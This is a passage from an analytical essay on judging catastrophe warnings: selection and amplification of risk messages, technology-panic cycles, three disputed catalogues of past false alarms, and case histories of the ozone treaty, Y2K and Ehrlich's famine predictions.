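| 20 | 6% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 11% | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 0.04% |

If a television programme invites the most and least worried of the twenty experts, viewers will see two people whose estimates differ by a factor of dozens only because of luck. A viewer who has learned to discount warnings but not reassurances will end up with an estimate that is much too low.

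The example assumes that the analysts are equally competent and know the same things. In practice, the most worried analyst may be worried because she has seen the test results and the others haven't. Discounting her estimate because it is the highest would then give too little weight to the best information in the group.

To check for selection, someone could ask all the analysts for their estimates, including those nobody has interviewed. Selection probably explains a public warner's high estimate if it is far above the group's median and she knows nothing the others don't, but not if the typical analyst is about as worried as she is. The survey can also suffer from selection if worried people are more likely to answer it. Even if everyone answers, it shows only whether her estimate is unusual, not whether it is accurate, since the whole group may be wrong.

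Selection affects which dangers people hear about, as well as which experts they hear from. In his Palladium essay, Landau-Taylor lists several possible disasters that never caused mass anxiety, including engineered pandemics, electromagnetic pulse weapons and "gray goo", a swarm of tiny self-copying machines. He thinks they stayed obscure partly because they fit the story of an industrial civilisation destroyed by its own hubris less well, and partly because the most competent activists chose other causes. If he is right, how widely a danger is feared is a poor guide to its size, and some obscure dangers may deserve more attention than they get.

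### How warnings grow and recur

The message may also change on its way to the public. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why risks that technical experts consider minor often cause strong public concern. They described a first stage in which information about the risk passes between people and organisations, and a second in which society reacts to it. Their "amplification stations" include the scientist who reports the assessment, the news media, cultural groups and personal networks. The reactions have further effects, which Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, compares to ripples.

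Public alarm can exceed the danger even when nobody lies or reasons especially badly. Suppose a laboratory finds a harmless trace of radioactive material in a river. A newspaper puts the word "radioactive" in its headline, and shoppers stop buying the local fish. The fishermen lose money, and reporters write about their losses, which seems to confirm that the contamination was serious.

In a 2015 experiment by Moussaid and colleagues, described by Jagiello and Hills (2018), people passed a message on a controversial topic along a chain, and the retelling made the risk seem greater. But Kasperson and colleagues also allow that social processes can weaken a message, so their framework doesn't predict whether a particular warning will be amplified or weakened. It also judges amplification against the experts' assessment, so if the experts missed something, the supposed amplification may bring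 the public closer to the truth.

Researchers can test whether retelling exaggerates a danger by following one message from the original report to the public. If the danger sounds worse with each retelling while the evidence stays the same, the retelling is responsible. If concern grows after new measurements, people may just be responding to them.

Some fears return in almost the same form with each new technology. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with the American paediatrician Mary Preston, who studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded in 1941 that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. She compared the way many of them consumed these dramas to the way an alcoholic drinks. A few years earlier, the director of a child study association had warned that "no locks will keep this intruder out". People in the eighteenth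 century had worried about addiction to novels, and later generations worried about television, online games and smartphones.

Orben divides the cycle into four stages. First, people become alarmed, partly because they assume a technology changes society by itself and nobody can steer it. Politicians then take up the alarm, sometimes for their own gain, and hand the search for answers to scientists. The scientists start almost from scratch because they treat the technology as unlike any before it. Before they have a firm answer, a newer technology arrives and the cycle restarts.

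Evidence may do little to interrupt the cycle. An American task force concluded that television violence was a major contributor to violence in society, although, as Orben points out, important studies had already found that television did not make children more aggressive. A 1989 editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* urged professionals not to minimise television's effects just because the literature lacked "straightforward, statistically validated research".

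These cases mostly concern children's health and behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about warnings of catastrophe. They also show people losing interest in a technology before the research is finished, which doesn't prove that the worry was false. Orben's history is still useful for judging warnings, because a complaint that people have made about novels, radio and smartphones alike probably has little to do with smartphones in particular. A warning is more likely to reflect something real about a technology if it rests on a specific mechanism and would make no sense applied to radio.

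Landau-Taylor describes a similar cycle for fears that a technology will destroy civilisation. Intellectuals first show that it could do so if taken to some extreme. Some then describe vividly how this might happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions that they state openly. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest and move on to another fear, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument. On his account, the mistake is the jump from "possible in principle" to "happening soon", so other parts of the argument may be sound.

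Landau-Taylor argues that the public wants stories of technological apocalypse, and he supports this with the history of when they became popular. In the 1860s British intellectuals worried that industry would run out of coal, but ordinary people took almost no notice. Mass fear of technological apocalypse began right after the First World War, which he thinks damaged people's faith in progress. But the war also gave people good evidence that weapons were becoming more destructive, and Landau-Taylor says they reasoned correctly about this. The timing is therefore equally consistent with a new appetite for such stories and a new awareness of danger.

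When a danger shrinks, people should become less alarmed overall if they were responding to the danger, but stay about as alarmed and find something else to fear if they have an appetite for apocalypse. Landau-Taylor says that fear of nuclear winter faded mostly because the end of the Cold War and the success of disarmament campaigns left the media with little reason to raise it. But those events probably also made nuclear war less likely, so the example can't show which explanation is right.

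### Who gains from alarm and who gains from reassurance

Resources' *On prophecies of environmental doom* describes a dilemma: unjustified alarms lead to needless expense, but the political system seems to need a crisis before it acts. An advocate who accurately reports a 2% risk may therefore achieve nothing, so she has a motive to exaggerate it, especially if she expects listeners to discount what she says.

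In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, writes that companies and commentators have learned to use people's taste for apocalypse to win attention and audience share. He says this produces a self-reinforcing cycle of warnings about AI. A company might benefit from such warnings because they imply that its software is powerful.

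Lewis gives no evidence about any particular company. He assumes the fears are nonsense and then asks why people express them, so his account of their motives can't show that the fears are wrong. People can profit from saying true things. A company that calls its own product dangerous also invites regulation and may frighten its customers, so it isn't obvious that such warnings are profitable.

The history also counts against the strongest version of the accusation. According to Landau-Taylor, a critic of these warnings, the predictions of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and others to create today's AI companies. If so, the warnings came before the companies had anything to sell, although the companies can still exploit fears they didn't invent.

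Better evidence would come from comparing what executives say in public with what they write in private. If they privately gave much lower probabilities of catastrophe than they announced, that would largely prove the accusation that they exaggerate. The accusation would look weaker if they gave up substantial revenue because of the danger, or if former employees with no shares in the company gave similar probabilities. Even then, the executives might be sincere but mistaken.

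Some private evidence of this kind has come out about public reassurances. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, cite leaked documents showing that some regulated businesses deliberately recruited reputable scientists, media experts and politicians to call on if anyone linked their products to a hazard. They conclude that manufacturing doubt, disregarding evidence of risk and complaining of over-regulation appear to be a deliberate strategy for some industry groups and think tanks.

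Hansen and Tickner favour precaution, and their evidence concerns only some businesses. A scientist paid by a manufacturer may still be right that its product is safe. Signs of the strategy would be a difference between a company's internal findings and its public claims, or a body of research in which the conclusions depend on who funded it. If independent laboratories also find the product safe, the reassurance is probably accurate.

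The same strategy may have distorted the record of past warnings. Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that other writers had presented as needless regulation, and judged that only four met their definition of a false alarm. They suggest that deliberate efforts to discredit regulation could partly explain why so many of the others were seen that way. If they are right, some of the supposed false alarms now cited as reasons to ignore warnings were real dangers that an industry had played down.

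## Catalogues of past alarms and why they disagree

Hansen and Tickner accepted only four of 88 alleged false alarms as false (about 5%), which on its own would be a good reason not to discount warnings. The sociologist Allan Mazur judged 31 warnings about health and found 18 valid and 13 mistaken (42%). The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong examined 26 alarms about the environment and concluded that none of the forecasts behind them had been accurate, which puts the share of false alarms at 100%.

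These three estimates measure different quantities because the researchers collected different kinds of warning and disagreed about what makes a warning false. Both choices have a large effect on the result.

### Where the cases came from

Mazur (2004), in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, took his cases from Edward Lawless's earlier compilation of public controversies about technology between 1948 and 1971. They included fluoridated water, the pesticide DDT, the sweetener cyclamate, nuclear weapons tests and birth control pills. Using someone else's list makes it harder to leave out cases that contradict a conclusion. The age of the cases also helps. In a review for *Resources*, also titled *True Warnings and False Alarms*, the journalist J. W. Anderson explains that scientific opinion on many of them had changed since Lawless's book appeared in 1977. A catalogue of recent alarms would presumably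 contain many verdicts that will later change.

But Lawless listed controversies, and a warning becomes a controversy only if enough people pay attention to it. If an engineer wrote a worried memo in 1955 and her employer filed it away, her warning isn't on the list, whether or not she was right. A reviewer for the magazine *Choice*, whom Mazur's publisher quotes, said that nobody had done a comparable study of ignored warnings that later proved true. Nobody knows whether the ignored warnings were right more or less often than the famous ones.

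In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined a narrower claim, made by critics of the precautionary principle, that the principle produces a lot of needless regulation. The principle is roughly that governments should act on a suspected danger before scientists are certain of it. To find the critics' examples, the researchers searched the literature and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the 88 cases they collected came from a handful of works, including Mazur's book.

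Their result therefore measures how many of the critics' complaints held up, not how many warnings are false. Thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, isn't among the 88, because nobody complains that governments overreacted to it. A list of complaints leaves out warnings that everyone accepts were right, as well as false alarms too dull for anyone to complain about.

Hansen and Tickner, in their later chapter on the same cases, go further and say that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, meaning dangers on which regulators failed to act. Their evidence doesn't support a comparison of rates, because the false negatives come from a series of case studies whose first volume included only false negatives. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones. This is some evidence that false positives are rare, but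 it is weaker than a survey would provide.

Green and Armstrong looked for alarms similar to the one about global warming so that they could use the outcomes of those alarms to predict how it would turn out, a method they call structured analogies. Green (2011), in the unpublished manuscript *The Global Warming Alarm*, reports that a literature search and requests to experts produced 71 suggestions, of which 26 passed the screening. To pass, an alarm had to involve a forecast of human catastrophe arising from the effects of human activity on the physical environment, endorsement by experts, politicians and the media, and calls for strong action.

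The wording of the request may have influenced the suggestions. Green and Armstrong's request, which the statistician Andrew Gelman reproduces in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, was for other cases of "widespread alarm" over harm that people could avert only at considerable cost. Many people take "alarm" to mean a fuss about nothing, so they may have thought first of warnings that proved wrong. The screening also seems to have been loose at times. Global cooling made the list, although almost no expert in the 1970s predicted an ice age, as the Uehiro Oxford Institute's essay pointed out.

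### What counted as a false alarm

Mazur, who had 30 to 50 years of hindsight, called a warning valid if the technology turned out to be a real threat to health. Hansen and colleagues set two conditions for a false positive. First, regulators must have acted against the suspected danger, such as with a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label. Ordering more research didn't count. Second, scientists must later have reached at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the danger, which meant 67–95% on a scale borrowed from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

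To judge the second condition, they looked first to international scientific panels, then to national agencies, and used journal articles if neither had reviewed the question. When these sources disagreed, the researchers tended not to accept the case as a false positive. The counts below come from Hansen and Tickner's list of all 88 cases and their categories.

| Category | Cases | Example | Why they put it there |
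|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain | It damaged some sensitive forests |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones | Reviewers could not rule out harm from long-term use |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism | No regulator restricted the vaccine |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Nuclear power | Critics considered accidents but not waste or cost |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat | A ban would have created a different danger |
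| False positive | 4 | Saccharin | Regulators required a warning label, and the cancer seen in rats did not apply to people |

The vaccine shows the effect of the first condition most clearly. In 1998 a small study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Several large studies then found no association, and in 2004 ten of the study's authors withdrew their support for its findings. Meanwhile British parents had become frightened and vaccination rates had dropped. Almost anyone would call this a harmful false alarm, but for Hansen and Tickner it is not a *regulatory* false positive, because health agencies recommended the vaccine throughout.

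That definition is reasonable for studying regulation but poor for deciding whether to believe a warning, because it excludes false alarms that officials rightly ignored. The eleven unregulated alarms include the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer, but they are not necessarily all false, since the researchers put a case in this category whenever there had been no regulation, whether or not the claim was true.

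The second condition excludes even more cases. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 32 undecided hazards has a 60% chance of being harmless. About 19 of them would then be false alarms, yet Hansen and colleagues would count none, because 60% is below their 67% threshold. Some of the 32 may well be dangerous, but together the two conditions exclude 43 of the 88 cases without anyone having shown that the danger was real. A catalogue with a less demanding definition could easily report many times more than four false alarms from the same list.

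Demanding so much is defensible, because scientists find it hard to prove that something does no harm, especially when a disease takes decades to appear. Most of the reviews that Hansen and Tickner consulted found that mobile phones probably weren't a hazard in the first ten years of use, but few people had used one for longer. Critics who take the absence of proven harm as proof of safety are mistaken, as are defenders who count an unsettled case as a success for the warning.

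The nuclear power entry is harder to defend. Critics such as Hanson say that exaggerated fear of accidents held the industry back. Hansen and Tickner reply that accidents do happen, that nuclear plants also produce radioactive waste, and that American orders had begun to collapse for financial reasons before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. By late 1975 utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants and cancelled nine. The financial evidence is a good answer to the claim that public fear caused the American industry's collapse. But neither the finances nor the waste shows whether people overestimated the risk of accidents such as meltdowns.

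Two critics misdescribed the alarm over nitrites, which keep bacon pink and free of botulism, when they called it one of the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times. The danger had a known chemical basis, since nitrites can form carcinogens in the body, and the precaution was modest. American officials considered a ban in the late 1970s but decided against it because botulism is often fatal. Instead, they made producers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C that stops the carcinogens from forming. Nitrite residues eventually fell by four-fifths.

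A hazard can also be real but smaller than people warned. A US government research programme reported in 1996 that acid rain had harmed some sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States, but that most forests showed no known damage from it. Hansen and Tickner reasonably class acid rain as a real risk. Someone who had predicted the death of most American forests would still have been badly wrong, and you could not tell that from the category. None of the 28 real risks is evidence against overestimation unless we also know how much harm the warners expected.

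The four cases that survived are saccharin, the 1976 American vaccination campaign against a swine flu epidemic that never came, the planting of extra maize in 1971 for fear that a crop blight would return, and the long official reluctance to permit irradiation to kill bacteria in food. In two of the four, the feared danger was a natural disease. Hansen and Tickner also think that the officials mostly acted sensibly on what they knew. Nobody in 1977 could have known that the way saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats was irrelevant to humans. A false alarm of this kind doesn't show that anyone overestimated the danger at the time.

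Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that Hansen and colleagues had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real in their catalogue without anyone having demonstrated harm. He said they sometimes took a statistical association as proof of a cause, treated a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as the true value, or counted a risk as real because nobody knew a safe level of exposure. He also said they treated assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that the dangers of dioxin were real. Cox argued that such criteria can lead researchers to classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why Hansen and colleagues found so few false positives.

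If Cox is right, some of the 28 real risks should be reclassified, most of them as "the jury is still out". Calling them false positives would require strong evidence of safety, and weak evidence of harm isn't enough. His criticism therefore weakens the claim that a third of the critics' cases were real dangers more than it weakens the count of four false positives. Someone who wanted to raise that count would also have to relax the definition of a false positive.

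Hansen and colleagues returned to the dispute in a second 2007 article. In the later chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that interpreting the literature is partly subjective and other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently. They say they published their categories and criteria so that others could repeat the exercise, and that with so many cases they remain confident that genuine regulatory false positives are few. Having many cases limits the effect of a few careless verdicts, but it doesn't correct for a lenient criterion applied to many of the cases, which is what Cox accused them of.

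### How the 26 alarms got their scores

Armstrong, Green and Soon presented the third catalogue to a committee of the US Congress in *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* (2011). Green and Armstrong had each scored every alarm independently, giving +1 for an accurate forecast, 0 for a forecast of harm that turned out minor or nonexistent, and −1 for a forecast that was wrong about the direction of the effect. They found no accurate forecasts. Governments had intervened in 23 cases, and Green and Armstrong judged that none of the interventions had worked and that 20 had done harm.

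Two coders who work independently can catch each other's slips, but not an opinion they share. Armstrong told the committee that he and his colleagues had concluded that the global warming alarm came from an "anti-scientific political movement" before they looked for analogies. They also recommended that the government stop paying for climate research. Someone with strong views can still score a case correctly, but an outsider would want to see the reasoning. At the time of the testimony, Armstrong and his colleagues had posted short descriptions of only nine of the 26 cases. They did call their findings preliminary and ask others to contribute scores.

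The list looks suspect because it includes asbestos, which does cause lung disease, and lead in petrol, one of the dangers people remember having taken too lightly. The coders may have had in mind a specific asbestos prediction that proved exaggerated, but without a description nobody can check. The scale also has no obvious place for warnings that were right about a danger but wrong about its size.

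Gelman, who liked the general approach, checked the two cases he knew. One was the fear that electrical wiring causes cancer, which Green and Armstrong had scored −1. As far as Gelman knew, most experts believe wiring has no effect on cancer, so the score should be 0. A score of −1 would mean that living near power lines prevents cancer.

The other was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Gelman, who had worked on it for years, understood that it causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. Green and Armstrong scored this warning −1 as well. "Are they claiming that home radon exposure actually saves lives?" Gelman asked. He knew that a few people believed this, but it was hardly the expert consensus. He also objected that they described the government's response as a harmful intervention. The Environmental Protection Agency had mainly advised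 people to test their homes and fix the worst ones, and he guessed that most observers would say this had saved lives at a reasonable cost.

Phil, a commenter on the post, proposed different scores for radon. He gave the forecast +1 because the best studies had found more lung cancer at about the level of exposure where the government recommends action. He called the policy's net effect uncertain, since testing and repairs had surely saved lives but might not have saved enough to justify the expense and worry. He agreed with Green and Armstrong, and not Gelman, that the government had intervened, citing the testing of schools and military housing.

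The problem extends beyond radon, which is only one case in 26. Six of the hazards on the list (DDT, second-hand smoke, acid rain, damage to the ozone layer from the refrigerant gases called CFCs, radon and mercury in fish) also appear among the 88, where Hansen and Tickner class all of them as real risks. Adding asbestos and leaded petrol makes eight. If we rescored all eight as accurate, the share of failed forecasts would fall from 100% to 69%, which is still a majority, though the cases are not a random sample. This rescoring would be generous to the warners, since a real risk can still be smaller than predicted.

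Governments restricted CFCs, so a forecast of what would happen to the ozone layer without restrictions wasn't wrong just because the worst didn't happen. Green and Armstrong's scheme could still have recorded a prevented disaster by rating the policy effective. But they judged that no policy on their list had been effective, so by their scoring none of the 26 disasters was averted.

### One hazard and several verdicts

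Whether the warning about mercury in fish counts as a false alarm depends on the exact claim a researcher scores. Hansen and Tickner took the case from Mazur's book as an alleged false alarm and decided that the risk was real. Green and Armstrong counted it as a failed forecast. PJ Media's *Past Alarmism and the Future of Manmade Global Warming* (2011) gives their reasoning, which is that large doses of mercury are known to be harmful and the alarmists assumed, without checking, that very small doses were too. As a result, mothers and children avoided a healthy food.

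Both sides agree that enough mercury poisons people. Hansen and Tickner count a hazard as real if it exists and people are exposed to it, and people do eat fish that contains mercury. Green and Armstrong ask whether the small amounts in an ordinary diet do the predicted harm, and conclude that they don't. Advice to eat less fish could also be bad even if small doses do slight damage, because fish is nutritious. A researcher could therefore use the same facts to call the warning true because mercury is toxic, or false because the advice did more harm than good.

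The catalogues may not refer to the same mercury warning. Mazur's cases ended in 1971, while Green and Armstrong date the mercury alarm to 2004 and describe it as a fear about nervous system development. Evidence about one warning might not apply to the other.

Scoring the warnings about DDT raises a similar problem. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) made the pesticide notorious by warning that it could harm people as well as wildlife. Armstrong and colleagues list the case as "DDT and cancer". They say that nobody has found harm to people, and that millions have died of malaria and other diseases carried by mosquitoes, which DDT kills. Their summary mentions that the alarm was also about other species, but their account of the outcome omits them. Hansen and Tickner list the case as "DDT and malaria" and call the risk real. The warnings about birds and cancer were different claims, so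 giving DDT a single score is unfair to one of them.

A more useful catalogue would split each warning into separate, dated claims. It would state what the warner said would happen, to whom, how badly and under what policy. Other people would then score each claim without knowing which side had made it. Readers could then see which disagreements were about facts, although some disputes would remain because people also disagree about how much harm makes a risk worth mentioning.

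### Features that separated valid from mistaken warnings

Mazur wanted to know whether a newspaper reader could have told the valid warnings from the mistaken ones at the start. He compared the two groups on features that were visible then and found two that helped distinguish them.

Warnings proved valid more often when they came from a report of normal research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government agent or a citizens' campaign. A warning that appeared on its own was also more likely to be valid than one that appeared when the news was already full of other health threats. This fits the idea that an alarmed public lowers its standards and takes weak claims more seriously than it would in calmer times.

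Resources reports that warnings journalists or their sources had worked hard to promote were valid about as often as those that got routine coverage. Mazur's cases therefore give no support for either distrusting a warning or taking it more seriously because it gets heavy media coverage. However, every case on the list had received enough coverage to become a public controversy, so the comparison can't show how publicised warnings differ from those that nobody reported.

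There are reasons to be cautious about the other two features. With only thirty-one cases, anyone who compares enough features will find some that separate the groups by chance. Mazur also tested the features on the same cases in which he found them. A fair test would apply them to new warnings and wait to see which warnings proved valid. And because validity was judged by scientific consensus, warnings from mainstream research may have been more likely to count as valid, especially if similar institutions later reviewed the evidence.

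DDT shows how a listener could go wrong by applying the features mechanically. Carson had some scientific training but, as Mazur notes, she wrote as a journalist and citizen rather than as a researcher at an institution. Her warning also followed other alarms that her readers remembered, including a false one about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about thalidomide. Both features made her book look like a probable false alarm, although it raised questions about wildlife that deserved an answer. Anderson compares such rules to a bookmaker's odds, which are no reliable guide to a particular race. The rules could still help someone adjust a probability, provided the adjustment is modest.

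### Fears that partly came true

algon33's 2025 essay *The Doomers Were Right* turns the usual list of silly fears against the people who recite it. The essay argues that television and the internet did weaken people's ability to read difficult works, that machines did put textile workers out of a job, and that books did make people worse at memorising poetry, as Socrates is supposed to have feared. On this view, later generations laugh at the warnings because they no longer value what their ancestors lost. Few people today miss reciting epics from memory, but someone who had built a life around doing it might have called the loss a disaster.

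Scoring warnings entirely by present-day values can make accurate predictions look false. If a weaver in 1810 said that a machine would ruin him and it did, his prediction was correct, even though cloth later became cheap and his descendants decided that the benefits outweighed the harm. The catalogues sometimes classify a warning as accurate or false based on an opinion of the outcome.

But algon33 concedes that the warners got many details wrong. Coffeehouses did help rebels to organise, as predicted, but that does not vindicate the failed prediction that they would destroy society. Some people also feared that the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons would lead players to deal with devils. Algon33 counts this fear as partly vindicated because readers now accept orcs and devils as heroes in fiction. By that standard, it is hard to see how any fear of cultural change could be judged wrong.

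The essay's cases are no more representative than the ones it answers. They are the stock examples of a sceptic's speech, which algon33 reinterprets. A reader could reply with the many dates preachers have announced for the end of the world. Trading examples like this can't show whether people generally overestimate what a new technology will do.

### Health scares and threats to civilisation

Most of the hazards in these catalogues could never have destroyed a society. Saccharin, hair dye, radon and salmonella in eggs can harm only a limited number of people, even if the worst fears about them are true. Gelman objected for this reason to comparing such hazards with global warming. Power lines might at worst have given leukaemia to some children in a small part of the population, while a warming climate could flood whole regions. He thought people might still learn something about large risks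 from small ones, but only if they explained how they were extrapolating.

The extrapolation could fail in either direction. A health agency can count cancers in people who already drink a sweetener, so evidence against a mistaken warning is likely to appear within a few decades. Nobody can run such a study on a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so bad arguments that it will happen may survive longer. But people who claim that a technology could end civilisation usually face more ridicule than people who warn of minor harms, which might discourage poorly supported claims. The catalogues don't measure either effect.

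Armstrong and colleagues include some fears about catastrophes, such as global cooling, the loss of farmland to erosion, and three waves of predictions (in 1798, 1968 and 1972) that population growth would cause famine. These are the closest thing in the three catalogues to a record of warnings about catastrophe, but there are only a handful, several are versions of the same argument, and population growth isn't a technology.

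None of the lists is a sample of all warnings, or even of all health warnings. To draw one, someone would have to choose a period and a set of sources in advance, perhaps every safety memo, journal article and newspaper report from certain years, and follow up each warning whether or not it became famous. That would be tedious, and much of the old material no longer exists. Until someone does it, 5%, 42% and 100% are only the shares of false alarms in three particular collections, and none can serve as the base rate for a new warning.

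## Case histories of warnings that were heeded, mistaken or ignored

To judge a warning about a disaster that never came, we need to know what would have happened if everyone had ignored it. A warning that prompts effective action makes its own prediction false. If engineers repair a cracked dam after a warning that it will fail, someone who never saw the cracks may later count the warning as a false alarm.

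The same reasoning can excuse a worthless prediction. Someone who predicts without evidence that a dam will burst can later claim that repairs prevented it, even if the dam was sound. We can't use the five cases below to estimate how often warnings are right, because they are famous cases and not a representative sample. But historians and scientists know enough about each case to estimate what would have happened if people had acted differently.

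### The ozone layer with and without a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed in *Nature* that CFCs destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, where it shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation. Laboratory measurements, observations of the atmosphere and computer models later supported their hypothesis, and governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to restrict CFCs. Manufacturers had mostly stopped making them by the mid-1990s, and the ozone layer did not collapse.

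In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated what the treaty prevented by comparing the atmosphere's expected future with one in which ozone-depleting gases kept increasing by 3% a year after 1974. In the simulation, the unregulated atmosphere had lost about two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. The losses were largest near the poles, but ozone also collapsed over the tropics in the 2050s. The intensity of ultraviolet radiation at the ground doubled. Richard Stolarski, a co-author who had worked on ozone chemistry since the 1970s, said the result went a little beyond what he had expected.

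The simulation probably exaggerates what the treaty achieved. Growth of 3% a year from 1974 to 2065 multiplies the amount of gas by about fifteen, and it is hard to believe that people would have let the ozone disappear for ninety years without acting. More likely, they would have agreed on a treaty later, after much more damage. The blog post *It's official* also points out that the model omits the warming of the sea surface by the extra CFCs, which are greenhouse gases, and doesn't fully account for how more ultraviolet light would affect the chemistry of the lower atmosphere.

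A more basic objection is that the modellers used the warners' theory, so if that theory were wrong, the simulated disaster would be wrong too. But *What would have unregulated CFCs done to the ozone layer?* (Newman, 2008), a draft of the study, also raises the question of whether the gases are decreasing and ozone is increasing, as the treaty should have caused them to do. Observers can answer that without a simulation. Scientists had also reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, before the treaty took effect, so the world had already seen the beginning of what the warners feared.

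Someone who accepted Green and Armstrong's score for CFCs without question would discount the next warning because people had acted successfully on the warning about CFCs.

### When "we prevented it" is a fair defence

Some simple arithmetic helps to separate good uses of this defence from bad ones. Let r be the probability, before anyone acts, that the danger is real, meaning that disaster will follow if nobody does anything. Let e be the probability that the precaution works if the danger is real. Disaster can then fail to arrive either because there was no danger, with probability 1 − r, or because the precaution worked, with probability r × e. Once the date has passed quietly, the probability that the danger was real is

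r × e / (1 − r + r × e).

Suppose r was 50%. If the precaution was certain to work, the formula still gives 50%, so the quiet outcome is no evidence either way. If it had only a 10% chance of working, the formula gives about 9%, so the quiet outcome is strong evidence that there was never much danger.

A warner who says "we prevented it" assumes that e was high, and a sceptic who says "nothing happened" assumes that it was low, so both need evidence about e. The result can never be higher than r, the probability we assigned before the date passed, so a warner can't cite a quiet outcome as proof of having been right.

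The defence that action prevented the harm is fair if separate evidence shows that the danger existed and that the action could remove it. Damage that occurred before anyone acted, or in places where nobody did, is good evidence of danger. The action must also have been large enough and early enough to matter. It helps if the person giving the warning said beforehand what would happen with and without the action, because otherwise any outcome can be made to fit the warning.

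Critics have a matching obligation, because a quiet outcome after a ban doesn't by itself meet Hansen and Tickner's standard for a false positive.

### Countries that did little about the year 2000

The year 2000 computer bug, unlike the ozone layer, allows a comparison with people who took much less action. By late 1999 few experts expected civilisation to end. The economist John Quiggin writes in *Y2K* that the dominant view was that most large organisations in English-speaking countries had fixed their systems in time, but that the results elsewhere would be dire. Governments advised travellers to avoid countries such as Italy and Russia and withdrew non-essential embassy staff. Many people also expected large numbers of small businesses to fail.

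Estimates of what the Y2K repairs cost vary widely. Pinker puts the figure at about a hundred billion dollars, The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* at about 300 billion, and The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) at nearly £400 billion. Not much broke when the date came. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* mentions an American spy satellite that was out of action for a few days and some trouble with a web browser.

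The prediction about Italy is the most informative one because it concerned people who hadn't made enough repairs, so repairs can't explain why the predicted disaster didn't happen. People who had managed the repairs noticed at once that the forecast had failed. *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse*, a press report that the Cult Education Institute reposted, quotes Maggie Parent, who represented the bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter in an international group on the bug, as saying, "We expected there to be some significant blowouts."

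Defenders of the spending have two good replies. The CFO argues that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. The Conversation adds that the comparison ignores software patches. A bakery in Milan that did nothing may have been running a program that its supplier had already repaired. If so, the unprepared got some of the benefit of other people's repairs, and comparing them with the prepared understates how useful those repairs were.

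I put more weight on the patches than on the coping, because Italy was a rich country with plenty of computers. But patches couldn't fix a company's custom-built programs or the older hardware that engineers had to replace, and the experts who wrongly predicted trouble in Italy presumably knew that patches existed.

Quiggin (2005), in *Y2K scare*, concludes that the spending was largely wasted. He argues that evidence available in early 1999 should have persuaded governments and companies to adopt a cheaper policy of "fix on failure", repairing a system only if it breaks. That seems right for a payroll program, where a failure means people get paid late, but it would be reckless for a system whose first failure could kill someone. The quiet outcome in Italy therefore counts heavily against the last and broadest part of the repair effort, but much less against repairs to essential systems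 at banks and power companies.

The experience of the countries that did little lowers the estimate of r in the formula, but not to zero, since the bug existed and did cause faults. Nobody has shown that the repairs averted a worldwide disaster.

### Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich's predictions are harder to defend this way than the computer experts' warnings. Ehrlich, an entomologist at Stanford University, became famous for *The Population Bomb*, published in May 1968. It opens by declaring that the battle to feed humanity is over and, as quoted in Reason's *More Paul Ehrlich Revisionism*, predicts that hundreds of millions of people will starve in famines in the 1970s. A version quoted in a profile of Ehrlich on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap extends the period to the 1980s and says that the deaths will come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". He had also written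 that India couldn't possibly feed another two hundred million people by 1980.

Ehrlich gave no probability, but he wrote as if the famines were almost certain. His prediction also can't be defended by saying that people heeded it, because he said no crash programme could prevent the famines. If a programme did prevent them, it would prove the prediction wrong.

The famines he described didn't happen. Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) reports that food supplies have grown faster than population on every continent over the past sixty years, and that India soon became a food exporter. A Cambridge University Press blog post gives much of the credit to the Green Revolution, the spread of new high-yielding wheat and rice varieties.

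Ehrlich's book was not a heeded warning, because agronomists such as Norman Borlaug had developed the new crops before it appeared. There might have been terrible famines without those crops, which would make his worry about population more reasonable. But Genetic Literacy Project says that the warning was already out of date when he made it. He could have known this, because technological optimists were pointing to the large increases in crop yields up to the late 1960s, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*. Econlib (2014) also criticizes his timing, using the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda's record of famines in the fifty years before the book.

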